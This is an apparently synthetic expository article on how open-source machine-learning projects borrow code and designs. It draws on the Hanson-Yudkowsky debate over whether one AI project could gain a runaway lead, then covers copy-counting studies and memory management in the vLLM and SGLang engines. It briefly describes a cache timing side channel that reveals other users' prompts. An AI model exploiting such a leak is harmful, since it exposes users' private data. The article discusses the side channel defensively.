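# Code and design sharing among open-source machine-learning projects, and its effects on the pace and safety of AI development

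## The question and the three ways projects borrow

Developers of open-source software publish its source code on terms that let anyone read, change and share it. Much of the software that trains and runs AI models is open source, and its developers borrow heavily from one another. They install each other's packages, copy each other's files into their own projects, and write their own versions of ideas they have read about elsewhere. Both speed-ups and mistakes can spread from one team to its rivals this way. How often and how quickly this happens affects whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest, and whether anyone can keep track of the errors that spread with the code.

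### Would improvements stay local?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one project might pull ahead of the others, in a long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mainly of those posts, along with the transcript of a live debate and a later technical report. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might go from obscurity to dominance within weeks, partly because he expected AI systems to exchange very little of what they had learned and few improvements to their programs. If they could exchange these readily, a gain in one system would soon become a gain in all.

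He argued from the state of the field in 2008. Somebody writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but that was raw data, and nobody supplied an understanding of chess that a new system could use directly. He argued that even two AIs with the same source code would form separate concepts on first seeing an apple, and that what they learned afterwards would be "effectively written in a different language". Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different architectures, or basic designs. He thought code would also be hard to share, because an AI can modify its own program far more easily than it can sell the modification to an AI with a different program. He allowed an exception for a new general algorithm that many systems could use, though he noted that few algorithms had ever been widely adopted. He therefore expected improvements, and the further improvements built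 on them, to stay mostly where they were made.

Hanson replied three days later that the variety was a passing stage. New technologies start out in many styles, he wrote, citing steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail as ones that lost. Once people build them in earnest, they learn what works, standards settle, and competitors turn to small variations on the accepted design. Academic researchers could get by with incompatible systems because they cared more about papers than products, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He had already listed leaks and shared standards among the factors that limit a winner's margin, because leaks let rivals copy the leader and common standards help them use what leaks.

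Hanson and Yudkowsky held their live debate in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky still held that AI projects "tend to rewrite their own code". He granted that they import published libraries, but he thought a project that relied only on published work and its own further code would lose far less than a country that withdrew from world trade. Hanson pointed out that programming languages with many users accumulate improvements faster. He also argued that a team might have, say, thirty insights that its rivals lack, but if the rivals have thirty others and everyone leaks, no team has a large overall lead.

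They did agree that, with all other speeds constant, faster improvement inside one project makes a runaway lead more likely. For measuring sharing, then, how long an idea takes to spread matters as much as whether it spreads. An idea that reaches rivals after a year does little to restrain a project that needs only a month to turn a small lead into a decisive one.

Yudkowsky softened his position somewhat in his 2013 technical report. He wrote that China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, pulled ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements spread to the chimpanzees. AI might resemble either case. Open-source chess programs, he wrote, had "undeniably led to faster progress" through the sharing of algorithms, and this, with Hanson's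 argument, had persuaded him that a world of many AIs advancing together was "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local outcome, mainly because he thought the returns on self-improvement would be large enough to outweigh everything else. Evidence about sharing does not bear on how large those returns would be.

The two men also drew opposite lessons for safety. If one project wins everything, the outcome depends on how careful its builders were, so Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to lead by a comfortable margin, and he told the Jane Street audience that he would prefer more secrecy. Hanson advised anyone who fears a single dominant winner to favour whatever narrows the gaps between projects. Wide sharing would not remove the danger on either view. Yudkowsky observed that somebody would still have to work out how to make an AI friendly to humans before the whole population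 of AIs took off. *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* starts from Hanson's premise of many organisations that share ideas and grow peacefully, but still concludes that keeping humans alive becomes a less and less profitable use of resources and that their property rights may not last.

Sharing code also affects safety in a simpler way, because a flaw in code that many projects run exposes all of them. A single fix can protect them all if it reaches every copy.

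### How the forecast has fared

Readers who returned to the debate some fifteen years later disagreed about who had won this point. Those who sided with Hanson first pointed out that designs had converged. Most large models now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. Developers also reuse learned content. They routinely apply a trained model's internal representations to new tasks, and they can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training.

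Others would have sided with Yudkowsky on this point, objecting that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard what the old one had learned. Averaging works well when models share a starting point and the early part of their training, but models from different developers generally do not. There is also no easy way to transfer a fact from one independently trained model to another. Developers can train a model on text that another model wrote, as hobbyists did with the output of OpenAI's GPT-4, but the new model then learns from examples rather than taking parts from the other model.

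Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky disappears once code and designs are distinguished from learned content. Engineers can read and adapt code and designs, but learned content is stored in weights that have meaning only within a particular model. The record since 2008 fairly clearly favours Hanson on code and designs. It is mixed on learned content, where Yudkowsky's apple example holds up better than the convergence on transformers would suggest.

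Even on code, the test is only partial, because Yudkowsky was talking about AIs that modify themselves. In an open-source project, a human engineer can read a rival's paper and rewrite the method to fit a different program, which is the translation he thought early AIs could not do for each other. Heavy sharing among such projects does undercut his premise, since he took the state of the field as evidence and challenged others to show why it would change. But it doesn't show what happens to an improvement that a system makes to itself and nobody outside sees.

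### Dependencies, copied code and borrowed designs

A repository is a project's store of files and the history of changes to them. Many open-source projects keep theirs on the website GitHub. Each change in the history, called a commit, records an author's name, a date and usually a short explanation. A fork is a full copy of a repository that somebody then develops separately. A licence sets out what others may do with the code. Common permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use as long as the copyright and licence notices stay with the copy. When one project takes code from another, the source is called the upstream project and the recipient the downstream project.

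The two kinds of program that matter most in machine learning are training libraries and serving engines. A training library uses data or rewards to adjust a model's weights. A serving engine runs the finished model and answers many users' requests at once, producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because many models are transformers, a single engine can serve models from many developers, and a technique that speeds up one engine will often work in others.

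*Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) distinguishes three ways open-source projects reuse each other's work: through dependencies, by copying, and by adopting knowledge. A dependency is another project's package that a program installs and calls without bringing the source code into its own repository. The paper's example is a web application that uses React, a library for building web pages, which itself relies on many other libraries. A package manager, such as pip for Python, fetches the package and whatever that package needs. When downstream users upgrade, they get both the upstream developers' repairs and any new faults.

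Copied code is source, from a small utility function to a whole file, that a developer takes from another project and keeps in their own repository, with or without changes. Copying is quick and common across open source, but it cuts the link to the original project. Later fixes there don't reach the copy until someone notices the problem and makes the same change by hand. Jahanshahi and colleagues warn that as copies pass from project to project, the record of who wrote the code and under what licence can be lost. Vulnerable versions can survive in popular repositories as well as in abandoned ones, where others may still find and copy them.

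A borrowed design is a method or structure that developers take from another project and implement in their own code. Jahanshahi and colleagues give the example of a team that builds its software as microservices, a set of small programs that work together, following the pattern of successful open-source projects. In machine learning, the design is more often an algorithm. Because no code is copied, programming errors in the original don't carry over, but flaws in the method do, and rewriting can introduce new errors. This kind of borrowing is the hardest to count. Jahanshahi and colleagues say that few researchers have described it in detail, and they infer it from broader discussions of how open source influences software development.

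A project can borrow the same feature in all three ways over time. The developers of a serving engine might install a competitor's package to try a faster routine, later copy in only the two files they need, and finally write their own version because the copied files no longer fit. Anyone who counted only dependencies would see the installed package and wrongly conclude that the borrowing ended when it was removed.

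### What counts as evidence of borrowing

The traces that borrowers leave vary in quality. The best is a comment at the top of a file that names the project the code came from, often with a link and the original copyright notice. The borrower wrote it, and it is in the same file as the borrowed code. It can still be wrong about the code's ultimate origin, because the borrower may not know that the code in the credited project was itself taken from somewhere else.

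Identical code with dated commits is nearly as good, and researchers can search for it on a very large scale. For each distinct version of a file, Jahanshahi and colleagues find the first commit containing it in each repository. They count the earliest repository as the origin and pair it with every later repository that has the same version. Suppose a file appears in project A in January, in B in March and in C in June. The method yields the pairs A–B and A–C, although C's developers may well have taken the file from B. It therefore establishes that copies exist and roughly when they appeared, but not the chain of projects through which the file travelled.

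The method treats a file with even one altered character as a new version, so it misses edited copies and fragments pasted into larger files, and the count is therefore reported as a lower bound. It can also name the wrong origin, because the real author may have kept the file in a private repository or posted it on a website before anyone committed it in public. Commit dates can be unreliable too, since Git, the usual software for recording commits, takes them from the developer's computer and lets the developer set them by hand.

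A line in a project's documentation thanking another team for its ideas is weaker evidence of borrowing. It shows that the developers knew the earlier work and thought they owed it something, but readers can rarely tell from it which parts they took, or whether they copied the code or wrote their own.

Similarity to something another project published earlier is the weakest evidence of borrowing. Two teams may have worked from the same paper, down to its variable names and the order of its steps, without either having looked at the other's repository. They may both have copied a third project. Or they may have reached the same design independently, which is plausible when both are trying to run the same kind of model on the same chips and only a few arrangements are fast. Hanson's convergence could come about partly in this way, as people "slowly figure out what works better" and arrive at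 similar designs on their own, so a field full of similar programs does not by itself show that its members share.

Shared oddities are better evidence of copying than shared good ideas. Two competent engineers may independently find the same efficient solution, but they are much less likely to misspell the same variable, choose the same arbitrary constant or leave out the same check. Even so, both projects may have copied from a third source, and only the dated history of both repositories or a developer's own word can settle which project had the code first. A missing credit is poor evidence of independence, because people often remove headers and notices when they copy code.

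## How much copying has been counted

Nobody appears to have counted all the borrowing among machine-learning projects, but researchers have measured parts of it. One team searched nearly all public code for exact copies of files and found them in most projects. Another looked for similar files in nine deep learning frameworks, the general-purpose libraries developers use to build and train neural networks, and found that the frameworks had very few in common.

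### Exact copies across public code

To count exact copies, Jahanshahi and colleagues used World of Code, a research archive of public repositories from GitHub and other hosting sites. It held about 15.7 billion file versions from 108 million projects. Comparing every pair of versions would have taken more than a hundred billion billion comparisons, so they compared hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do. Git computes a hash for every file version it stores, so the team could trace each version by sorting a list of hashes by date. They estimated that a good workstation could do all of this in about six and a half days.

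Before counting copied files, the researchers grouped repositories that shared commits, so that an ordinary fork would not look like a project full of copies. They also removed files that tend to arise independently, such as empty files and templates that a common tool generates.

About 1.08 billion file versions, or 6.9 per cent, appeared in more than one project. Eighty per cent of projects held at least one version that had appeared earlier elsewhere, and 29 per cent were the earliest known source of at least one copied version. The paper reports that each copied version went to 24 other projects on average, but its totals (23.9 billion copies of 1.08 billion versions) give about 22.

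The 80 per cent and the 6.9 per cent are compatible, because a project needs only one copied file to count towards the 80 per cent. The lower figure also depends on how often developers edit their files. If someone changes a file a hundred times, the archive holds a hundred versions of it, and other developers may have copied only one. The share of files that somebody has copied at some stage is therefore probably higher than 6.9 per cent.

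Large projects copied files too. Jahanshahi and colleagues called a project large if it had more than 100 commits and more than 10 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Only about 1 per cent of projects qualified. In a sample of 640 million copies, 47 per cent of the file versions that large projects had copied came from smaller ones. Most of these came from medium-sized projects, and only 5 per cent came from projects with no stars and fewer than ten commits. A popular and well-tested program may still contain files from a project that few people have examined.

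The rate of copying also varied by programming language. Developers copied 6.4 per cent of Python file versions and 15.2 per cent of C file versions within two years of the file's creation. One likely reason is that C has no standard package manager equivalent to Python's pip, so C programmers have more cause to copy files by hand. Consistent with this, the share of JavaScript files that developers copied began to fall faster around 2010, when the npm package manager appeared, and levelled off at about 7 per cent in mid-2013.

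Jahanshahi and colleagues present the JavaScript case as an illustration and say that it needs further study. Package managers can't be the whole explanation, because the copied share of new files across all languages had already been falling since 2006. Perl also had the highest copying rate of any language, at 18.5 per cent, despite its large public archive of packages.

Most machine-learning programs are written mainly in Python, where exact copying is somewhat less common than average. Their fastest routines are usually written in C++ or languages for graphics processors (GPUs), for which the study gives no separate rates. The high figure for C is weak evidence that developers copy such low-level code more often.

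### What people copy, and why

Much of this copying passes on no programming knowledge. About a fifth of the file versions in one large sample were binary files, such as images and compressed archives. Developers had copied 9.5 per cent of these, against 7.0 per cent of the rest, so binary files made up roughly 27 per cent of everything copied. Developers who reuse an icon, a licence text or a standard starting template learn nothing from it about how the other project's software works. Some developers also commit all of a library's files to their own repository to protect themselves against unexpected updates. This copies a great deal of code, but in practice they are using a dependency that they installed by hand.

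The team also surveyed developers named on the commits. They wrote to 9,482 people and received 374 complete answers, about 4 per cent. Of the 162 who explained why they had needed a file, 39 wanted a particular function, 30 wanted a resource such as an image, a dataset or a licence, and 23 wanted a tool or a configuration file. Another 14 wanted templates, and 11 wanted parts of libraries. The researchers had chosen people who had handled many kinds of file, so these numbers show the range of reasons better than they show how common each one is.

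The answers also gave a rough check on the method, which did poorly at identifying where files originated. Of the developers identified in the data as a file's creators, 39 per cent said they had taken it from somewhere else, and 40 per cent of those identified as copiers said they had created it. Some of these supposed copiers may have been reusing their own work from another repository, while others may have forgotten copying the file or been reluctant to admit it. Of those who confirmed copying, 43 per cent named the project identified in the data as the source, and 48 per cent had found the file elsewhere.

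When developers copy a file from another copy instead of the original, repairs are harder to pass on, because the developers may not know which project to watch for them. Many would not be watching anyway. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers who copied files rated their concern about bugs in the file at less than 2 on average, and their concern about later changes to the original at a little over 2. This low concern is a problem if the file turns out to contain a security flaw.

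### Similar files in nine frameworks

In *Unraveling Code Clone Dynamics in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Assi, Hassan and Zou (2024) searched nine machine-learning frameworks for code clones, which are pieces of code that are identical or very similar, whether or not one was copied from the other. The frameworks were TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, JAX, MXNet, Paddle, Aesara, Ray and BentoML. The researchers ran a clone detector called SourcererCC on the Python files in each framework's last commit of each quarter, for 28 quarters. SourcererCC breaks code into names, keywords and symbols, and measures how many of them two files share.

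The researchers tried thresholds between 60 and 80 per cent and settled on 60, which they judged to give meaningful matches. Two files could therefore differ substantially and still count as clones. The researchers then examined the matching files by hand to find out what the files did, and followed them until they no longer matched.

Apart from the files that TensorFlow took over from Keras, they found only 20 pairs in seven years of history.

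| What the files did | Pairs | How long they matched | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and statistics | 8 | 5 quarters | JAX and TensorFlow; MXNet and PyTorch |
| Standard neural network designs | 5 | 0 to 2 quarters | Ray and TensorFlow; Ray and PyTorch |
| Making Python more efficient | 2 | 3 to 4 quarters | BentoML and TensorFlow; Paddle and PyTorch |
| Managing version numbers | 2 | 8 quarters | Ray and BentoML |
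| Training across several machines | 1 | 2 quarters | Ray and TensorFlow |
| Saving Python objects | 1 | 1 quarter | Aesara and BentoML |
| Exchanging messages | 1 | Under 1 quarter | BentoML and Paddle |

Few of these pairs seem to show one framework's developers learning from another's. Thirteen concern textbook material, such as the normal distribution and well-known types of network. Others probably have a common source outside both frameworks. Ray and BentoML both contained code from Versioneer, a tool that manages version numbers, and the match between Aesara and BentoML involved CloudPickle, a library for saving Python objects. In the clearest case of direct copying, Ray's developers adapted a TensorFlow tutorial on recognising handwritten digits into an example for users, which was not part of Ray's core.

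The short lifetimes are weak evidence of how long the borrowing lasted, because a match ends as soon as either file changes enough. JAX's developers added more mathematical functions to their file on the normal distribution until it no longer resembled its counterpart. PyTorch's developers moved their version of ResNet, a network for recognising images, into a separate package, which would have ended the match with Ray even if Ray's file had stayed the same.

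The merger of Keras and TensorFlow produced many more clones. Keras began as a separate library with a simple interface for defining networks. When developers built it into TensorFlow, they copied two whole Keras modules exactly, one for the layers of a network and one for ready-made models. Assi and colleagues date this to March 2018, but some of the copying may be older, because their TensorFlow data begin that month and TensorFlow had been public since 2015.

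The number of matching pairs fell from 73 in March 2018 to 42 in December 2019, and later stood at between 0 and 5. Part of the early fall came when Keras's developers moved two modules out of their main package. In a later release, they made the Keras package pass all its functions on to the version inside TensorFlow. Keras then depended on TensorFlow code that had started as a copy of Keras, and the clone count dropped almost to zero just as the two projects became most closely tied.

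### Why the two counts are so far apart

A project counted towards the 80 per cent if it had ever had even one file in common with any of 108 million others. The framework study by Assi and colleagues compared nine projects, which make only 36 possible pairs, and counted similar files only if both projects contained them at the end of the same quarter. World of Code keeps every file version that a project has published, so a copy deleted after a week still counts there, but the framework study would usually have missed it.

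The projects also differed greatly in size. In a sample from World of Code, the typical project had one author and five commits. The smallest of the nine frameworks had about 2,100 commits and the largest more than 130,000. Developers of a large framework have to adapt copied code to an elaborate structure, after which it may no longer look much like the original. They also have less use for the templates and school exercises that account for some of the copying elsewhere. The matching rule can't explain the gap, since a 60 per cent threshold is much looser than a test for identical files and should have turned up more copies.

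Like the search for identical hashes, the clone detector overlooks code that developers paste into larger files. If someone copies a 40-line function into a file of 800 lines, the copied lines are only 5 per cent of the text, far below the 60 per cent threshold. The detector can find moderately edited copies of whole files. Assi and colleagues examined only Python code. Much of the heavy computation in these frameworks runs in C++ and GPU code, so they did not count copying in the parts where speed matters most.

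Neither team set out to count dependencies, which can give a different picture of who relies on whom. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, ranked organisations by the activity around their AI repositories on GitHub. Microsoft's repositories had the most stars and commits. But public projects depended on packages from Explosion, a German company that makes the language-processing library spaCy, about ten times as often as on Microsoft's. The data did not cover private projects, where Microsoft's packages may be used more.

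Both counts also omit borrowed designs, so the 20 pairs show little about how much framework developers learn from one another. They are good evidence, though, that these developers seldom keep whole Python files for long after copying them from one another.

### Copies within a single program

Developers of machine-learning applications seem to copy freely within their own projects. In *Clones in Deep Learning Code*, Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues (2021) compared 59 deep learning applications in Python with 59 other Python programs and found that cloned code made up a significantly larger share of the deep learning applications. They saw the same tendency in Java and C#, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the samples were small, with 6 and 14 deep learning projects.

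The researchers attribute this copying to how people develop models. A developer who has one working model often copies its code to try a different configuration. In the BerryNet project, for example, two files in the same folder contained an identical function for measuring how much two boxes in an image overlap. The researchers classified 595 cloned fragments from six projects by hand and found 36 per cent in code that constructs a model, and about 19 per cent each in code for training and for preparing data. Half of the clones that later bug fixes touched were in model construction code.

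Even within one repository, developers can fix one copy of a piece of code and miss another. Assi and colleagues describe two similar PyTorch optimizers, which adjust a model's weights during training. One developer changed the first but not the second, and a different developer made the matching change later.

Jebnoun and colleagues also describe a standard classification of clones, which helps show what the counts leave out. Type 1 clones are identical apart from spacing and comments. Type 2 clones may also differ in names or data types, and type 3 clones also have lines added, removed or changed. Type 4 clones do the same job with differently written code. The researchers searched only for the first three types, as most clone detectors do. If a developer borrows a design but writes the code from scratch, the result would usually be type 4, if it counted as a clone at all.

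### Licences on copied code

Copying a file can also break the terms of its licence. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) used a newer edition of World of Code and found about 1.8 billion pairs of projects in which one had copied at least one file from the other. The study compared the licences on each side and rated the risk that the copying broke their terms. Even though it used the lowest-risk combination when a project had several licences, it rated 55 per cent of the pairs as high risk. The share was 39 per cent among the 212 million pairs with at least ten copied files, where the copying was more likely to be deliberate.

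Missing licences were the main cause. In the largest high-risk group, about 605 million pairs, neither project had one. Copyright law reserves all rights to the author by default, so nobody had given permission for the copying, even if the author would have allowed it. These figures measure legal uncertainty and do not establish that anybody broke the law. The researchers looked only for files with "license" in their name or folder, so they missed terms in a general introduction or at the top of a source file.

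Many large machine-learning projects use permissive licences, and the study rates copying between them as free of problems. That is correct for licence compatibility, but the researchers did not check whether copiers had kept the required notices. For such projects, a missing credit is the more likely breach. Disputes over programs rewritten with AI are different, because there may be no matching file.

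The researchers also checked whether ordinary dependency records would have revealed the copying. They examined 57,341 high-risk pairs with at least ten copied files and found signs in only 2.43 per cent that the receiving project had ever imported a package from the source project. The proportion may differ among projects with clear licences, and the check could miss packages that a program loads in unusual ways. Even so, a security team that lists only the packages a program installs will overlook a great deal of copied code.

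### Knowledge that developers carry with them

Developers who work on several projects can take ideas from one to another without copying any code. Economists call this a knowledge spillover. Fershtman and Gandal studied it in *R&D Spillovers* (2008), using data from SourceForge, then the largest host of open-source projects. They built one network that linked projects with contributors in common, and another that linked contributors who had worked on the same project. The journal version, *Direct and indirect knowledge spillovers*, distinguishes direct spillovers between projects that share a contributor from indirect ones that pass through intermediate projects.

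Later work supports both routes. *Network dynamics and knowledge transfer in virtual organisations* (Gandal and Stettner, 2016) found evidence consistent with direct and indirect spillovers. Projects also tended to be more successful if their programmers worked on many others, beyond what the extra connections alone would explain. *Following the Code* (Gandal, Naftaliev and Stettner) measured copied code and shared programmers together. Projects that reused code did better, and shared programmers were still linked to success after accounting for reuse. The two routes therefore seem partly separate, and a count of copied files would miss one of them. Cause and effect are harder to establish, since successful projects may attract experienced programmers.

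Fairly few people may be able to carry knowledge this way. *An Empirical Analysis of Community and Coding Patterns* (2026) found that only 3 per cent of contributors to conventional open-source projects were active in two or more of the projects studied, compared with 10 per cent of contributors to projects with a social purpose. In the small field of quantum software, *Repositories, Contributors, and Continuity* (2026) identified 118 people who had contributed to more than one project.

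A small number of developers can still matter if they make the main technical decisions. For this reason, *The Strength of Weak Ties Between Open-Source Developers* (2024), which covers more than 37,000 projects, traces the earlier connections of core developers only. It also cautions that a connection shows only an opportunity to learn. For example, someone who has previously worked only on data visualisation may bring little that helps with TensorFlow.

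None of this research measures how often developers move between competing machine-learning projects, and the SourceForge data predate the current form of all nine frameworks. But the research suggests that if two serving engines share a contributor, a design may have passed from one to the other through that person, even if the files differ and neither project credits the other.

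## vLLM and SGLang: memory management shared between rival serving engines

vLLM and SGLang are open-source serving engines that compete for the same users, yet some of the same people created both. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, introduced vLLM in September 2023. Four months later, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Expressive LLM Inference with RadixAttention and SGLang*, presented SGLang. Lianmin Zheng, Ying Sheng, Cody Hao Yu, Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica are authors of both. Each project began with a better way to use the GPU memory in which a running model keeps its work on earlier tokens, and each later took up part of the other's method.

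### The key-value cache

A transformer takes account of earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. In every layer of the model, each token has three vectors, or lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, the layer compares its query with the key of every token up to that point, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

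oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, a is the weight, o is the output and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so an engine can store them instead of calculating them again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. Its size is simple to work out:

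bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 in the formula accounts for storing both a key and a value. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In many models, groups of heads share the same keys and values, so the formula counts only the distinct sets. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and usually runs with 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The older OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, needs about 800 KB per token. DeepSeek's recent models store a compressed form of the keys and values, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

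In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) calculated that Llama-3.1-8B leaves about 8 GB free on an NVIDIA L4, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. That is enough for at most 15 prompts of 4,096 tokens. This limit matters because a GPU produces text efficiently only when it works on many requests together. It has to read all the model's weights from memory for each new token, and one reading can serve the whole batch.

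Before vLLM, engines typically reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, large enough for the longest text the model could produce. For Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of 2,048 tokens, that is 256 MiB. If the prompt and reply total 300 tokens, they need only 37.5 MiB, and no other request can use the remaining 85 per cent until this one ends. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues tested, only 20 to 38 per cent of the cache memory held token data.

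### Paged attention

Kwon and colleagues took their solution from operating systems, which have long given programs memory in small pages of equal size. When vLLM starts, it reserves one large area of GPU memory and divides it into physical blocks. By default, each block has room for the keys and values of 16 tokens. vLLM treats a request's cache as a row of logical blocks, which it fills from left to right. For each request, a block table records which physical block holds each logical block and how many of its slots are full.

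Suppose a block holds four tokens and a prompt has seven. vLLM assigns the prompt two physical blocks, say 7 and 1. The prompt fills the first and takes three places in the second. The first token of the reply goes into the remaining place. The second needs a new block, so vLLM adds any free one, say block 3, to the table. When the request ends, all three blocks return to the pool. A request never wastes more than the empty places in its last block. With 16-token blocks, the 300-token request takes 19 blocks, or 38 MiB, instead of 256 MiB.

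The blocks can lie anywhere in memory because attention consists of sums. A kernel, or GPU routine, can fetch one block, work out its contribution, and add it to the running total. Looking up the blocks slows this step, and Kwon and colleagues found that their attention kernel took 20 to 26 per cent longer than the one in FasterTransformer, a serving library from NVIDIA. Their engine was still much faster overall because more requests fitted into memory. Smaller blocks would waste less space but use the GPU's parallel hardware less well, and a block size of 16 tokens worked well for most of the traffic they tried.

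Requests can also share blocks. If a user asks for two replies to one prompt, the block tables of both replies point to the same physical blocks, and vLLM counts how many replies are using each block. Before writing to a block for one reply while the other is still using it, vLLM makes a private copy. This technique, called copy-on-write, also comes from operating systems. In beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going at once, sharing saved between 38 and 66 per cent of the blocks.

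vLLM itself relied on earlier serving software. Its developers adapted their attention kernel from FasterTransformer's, which makes it copied code. They also rebuilt the batch after every token, so that a new request need not wait for the others to finish. Researchers had proposed this in Orca, an earlier engine whose code was not public, so anything the vLLM team took from Orca can only have been a design.

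### Two ways to reuse the opening of a prompt

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot, a set of worked examples, or the conversation so far. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts with the same opening produce identical cache entries for that opening. Storing these entries once saves memory and computation. Anwar and Keshvadi estimated that the limit on the L4 would rise from 15 prompts to 139 if they all shared the first 90 per cent of their tokens.

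Kwon and colleagues had already proposed that a service could reserve blocks for prompt openings known in advance, and vLLM later added a manual mechanism for this. SGLang's developers automated the process with a method they named RadixAttention, which keeps the cache after a request ends and stores it in a radix tree whose branches represent runs of tokens. When a prompt arrives, SGLang follows the tree from the root for as long as the tokens match, reuses the cache for that part, and adds the rest as a new branch. If two chats start with the same instructions and then diverge, SGLang splits the branch at the token where they first differ.

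When memory runs short, SGLang removes the least recently used leaf that no running request needs. Removing leaves first protects the shared openings nearer the root. SGLang also serves the waiting requests with the longest match in the cache first. *SGLang* (2023) proves that, for a batch known in advance, this order gives the highest possible rate of reuse, provided the cache can hold the longest request. The paper also warns that a request with little in common with the others might wait indefinitely.

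vLLM's developers kept their blocks and did without a tree. As they explain in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the tokens in a block, together with all the tokens before it, identify that block's contents. vLLM therefore calculates a hash from these tokens and looks it up in a table. If the hash is there, the new request can use the same physical block. In later versions, the hash of each block includes the hash of the one before it, so vLLM needn't go through the whole opening again each time.

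Only full blocks go into the table. A later edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives an example with blocks of four tokens, in which a new prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one. vLLM reuses the first two blocks, or 8 tokens, and recomputes the other two tokens, while SGLang's tree would match all 10.

Hashing carries a small risk that two different openings could, in theory, produce the same hash, and a request would then use cache entries that belong to another text. For services with many separate customers, vLLM's developers advised using SHA-256, a stronger hash function that vLLM has supported since version 0.8.3. It adds about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens. A tree that compares the tokens themselves avoids this risk, so vLLM's developers introduced the risk by building prefix reuse in their own way.

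Reusing cache entries across users creates another weakness. An attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and see whether the answer starts unusually quickly, which suggests that the prompt was already cached. vLLM lets a service add a secret value, or salt, to the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share entries. Any engine that shares a cache between users needs some such protection, even if its developers copied no code.

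### What the speed comparisons measured

Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as FasterTransformer and Orca at the same delay per token. They had to use their own reconstruction of Orca. Zheng and colleagues then reported that SGLang handled up to five times as much work as existing systems, including vLLM, and the figure in the SGLang paper is 6.4 times. SGLang's gain was large when requests shared long openings, but there was almost none in chats with long replies, where producing the reply takes most of the time.

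The SGLang team compared their engine with vLLM 0.2.5, which had no automatic prefix reuse. They explained in a footnote to the revised paper that they chose this older version because newer ones had by then partly adopted RadixAttention as an experimental option. The 6.4 figure therefore measures the benefit of having automatic prefix reuse over not having it.

Later benchmarks still showed SGLang well ahead, and people usually credited its finer-grained cache. Anwar and Keshvadi tested this explanation in November 2026 with simulated agent tasks on one L4 GPU. They used older releases, vLLM 0.6.3 and SGLang 0.4.1, so their results do not show how the current versions compare. With default settings and prompts of 8,192 tokens that were 90 per cent the same, the median wait for the first token was 64 times as long with vLLM as with SGLang. But the defaults also differed in their use of chunked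 prefill, which is unrelated to caching. SGLang split long prompts into chunks and continued other users' replies between them, while vLLM processed each long prompt in one go as other requests waited.

When the researchers turned on chunking in vLLM too, the gap in capacity shrank by 78 per cent at the load where it had been largest, and the gap in waiting times shrank by 30 to 67 per cent. At that load, vLLM's median wait was still 12 times as long as SGLang's, although the two engines' throughput differed by less than 5 per cent. The waits differed so much because unanswered requests queue up. If requests arrive 4 per cent faster than an engine can answer them, the backlog grows for as long as the test runs. A request arriving after ten minutes would wait roughly 25 seconds, and one arriving after twenty minutes would wait about 50. The reported ratio therefore depends partly on how long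 the benchmark ran.

SGLang kept one clear advantage, a shorter wait for the slowest requests. Under the same load, the 95th-percentile wait was 2.4 to 6.4 times as long with vLLM. Anwar and Keshvadi think this is most likely due to the order in which SGLang serves waiting requests, but they did not test that separately. The gap narrowed as prompts had more in common, and at high levels of sharing vLLM had the shorter wait. If SGLang's tree were the main cause, the gap should have grown.

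More recent results favor different engines. *PreSTO* (2026) ran two methods for sampling text on both engines and found SGLang 1.5 times as fast as vLLM with one and 2.1 times as fast with the other. vLLM's developers reported in 2026 that the cloud company DigitalOcean had used their engine to serve the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 397B and had ranked first among the 12 providers measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That ranking compares whole services, including their hardware. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) found NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM faster than vLLM in a test of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. TensorRT-LLM ran both models as a single unit, while vLLM ran them separately and lost time passing data between them. Which engine is fastest evidently depends on the task, the settings and the release, and none of these results shows an engine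 with a lasting lead under all conditions.

### Who took what from whom

SGLang's developers borrowed from vLLM in all three ways. In January 2024 they acknowledged that they had learned from the designs of six projects, including vLLM, and had reused some of their code. SGLang's introductory page still carried a similar note in 2026. SGLang stored its cache in pages from the start, with one token per page. vLLM is the obvious source of this design, but it may not be the only one, because the note also credits LightLLM, another serving engine.

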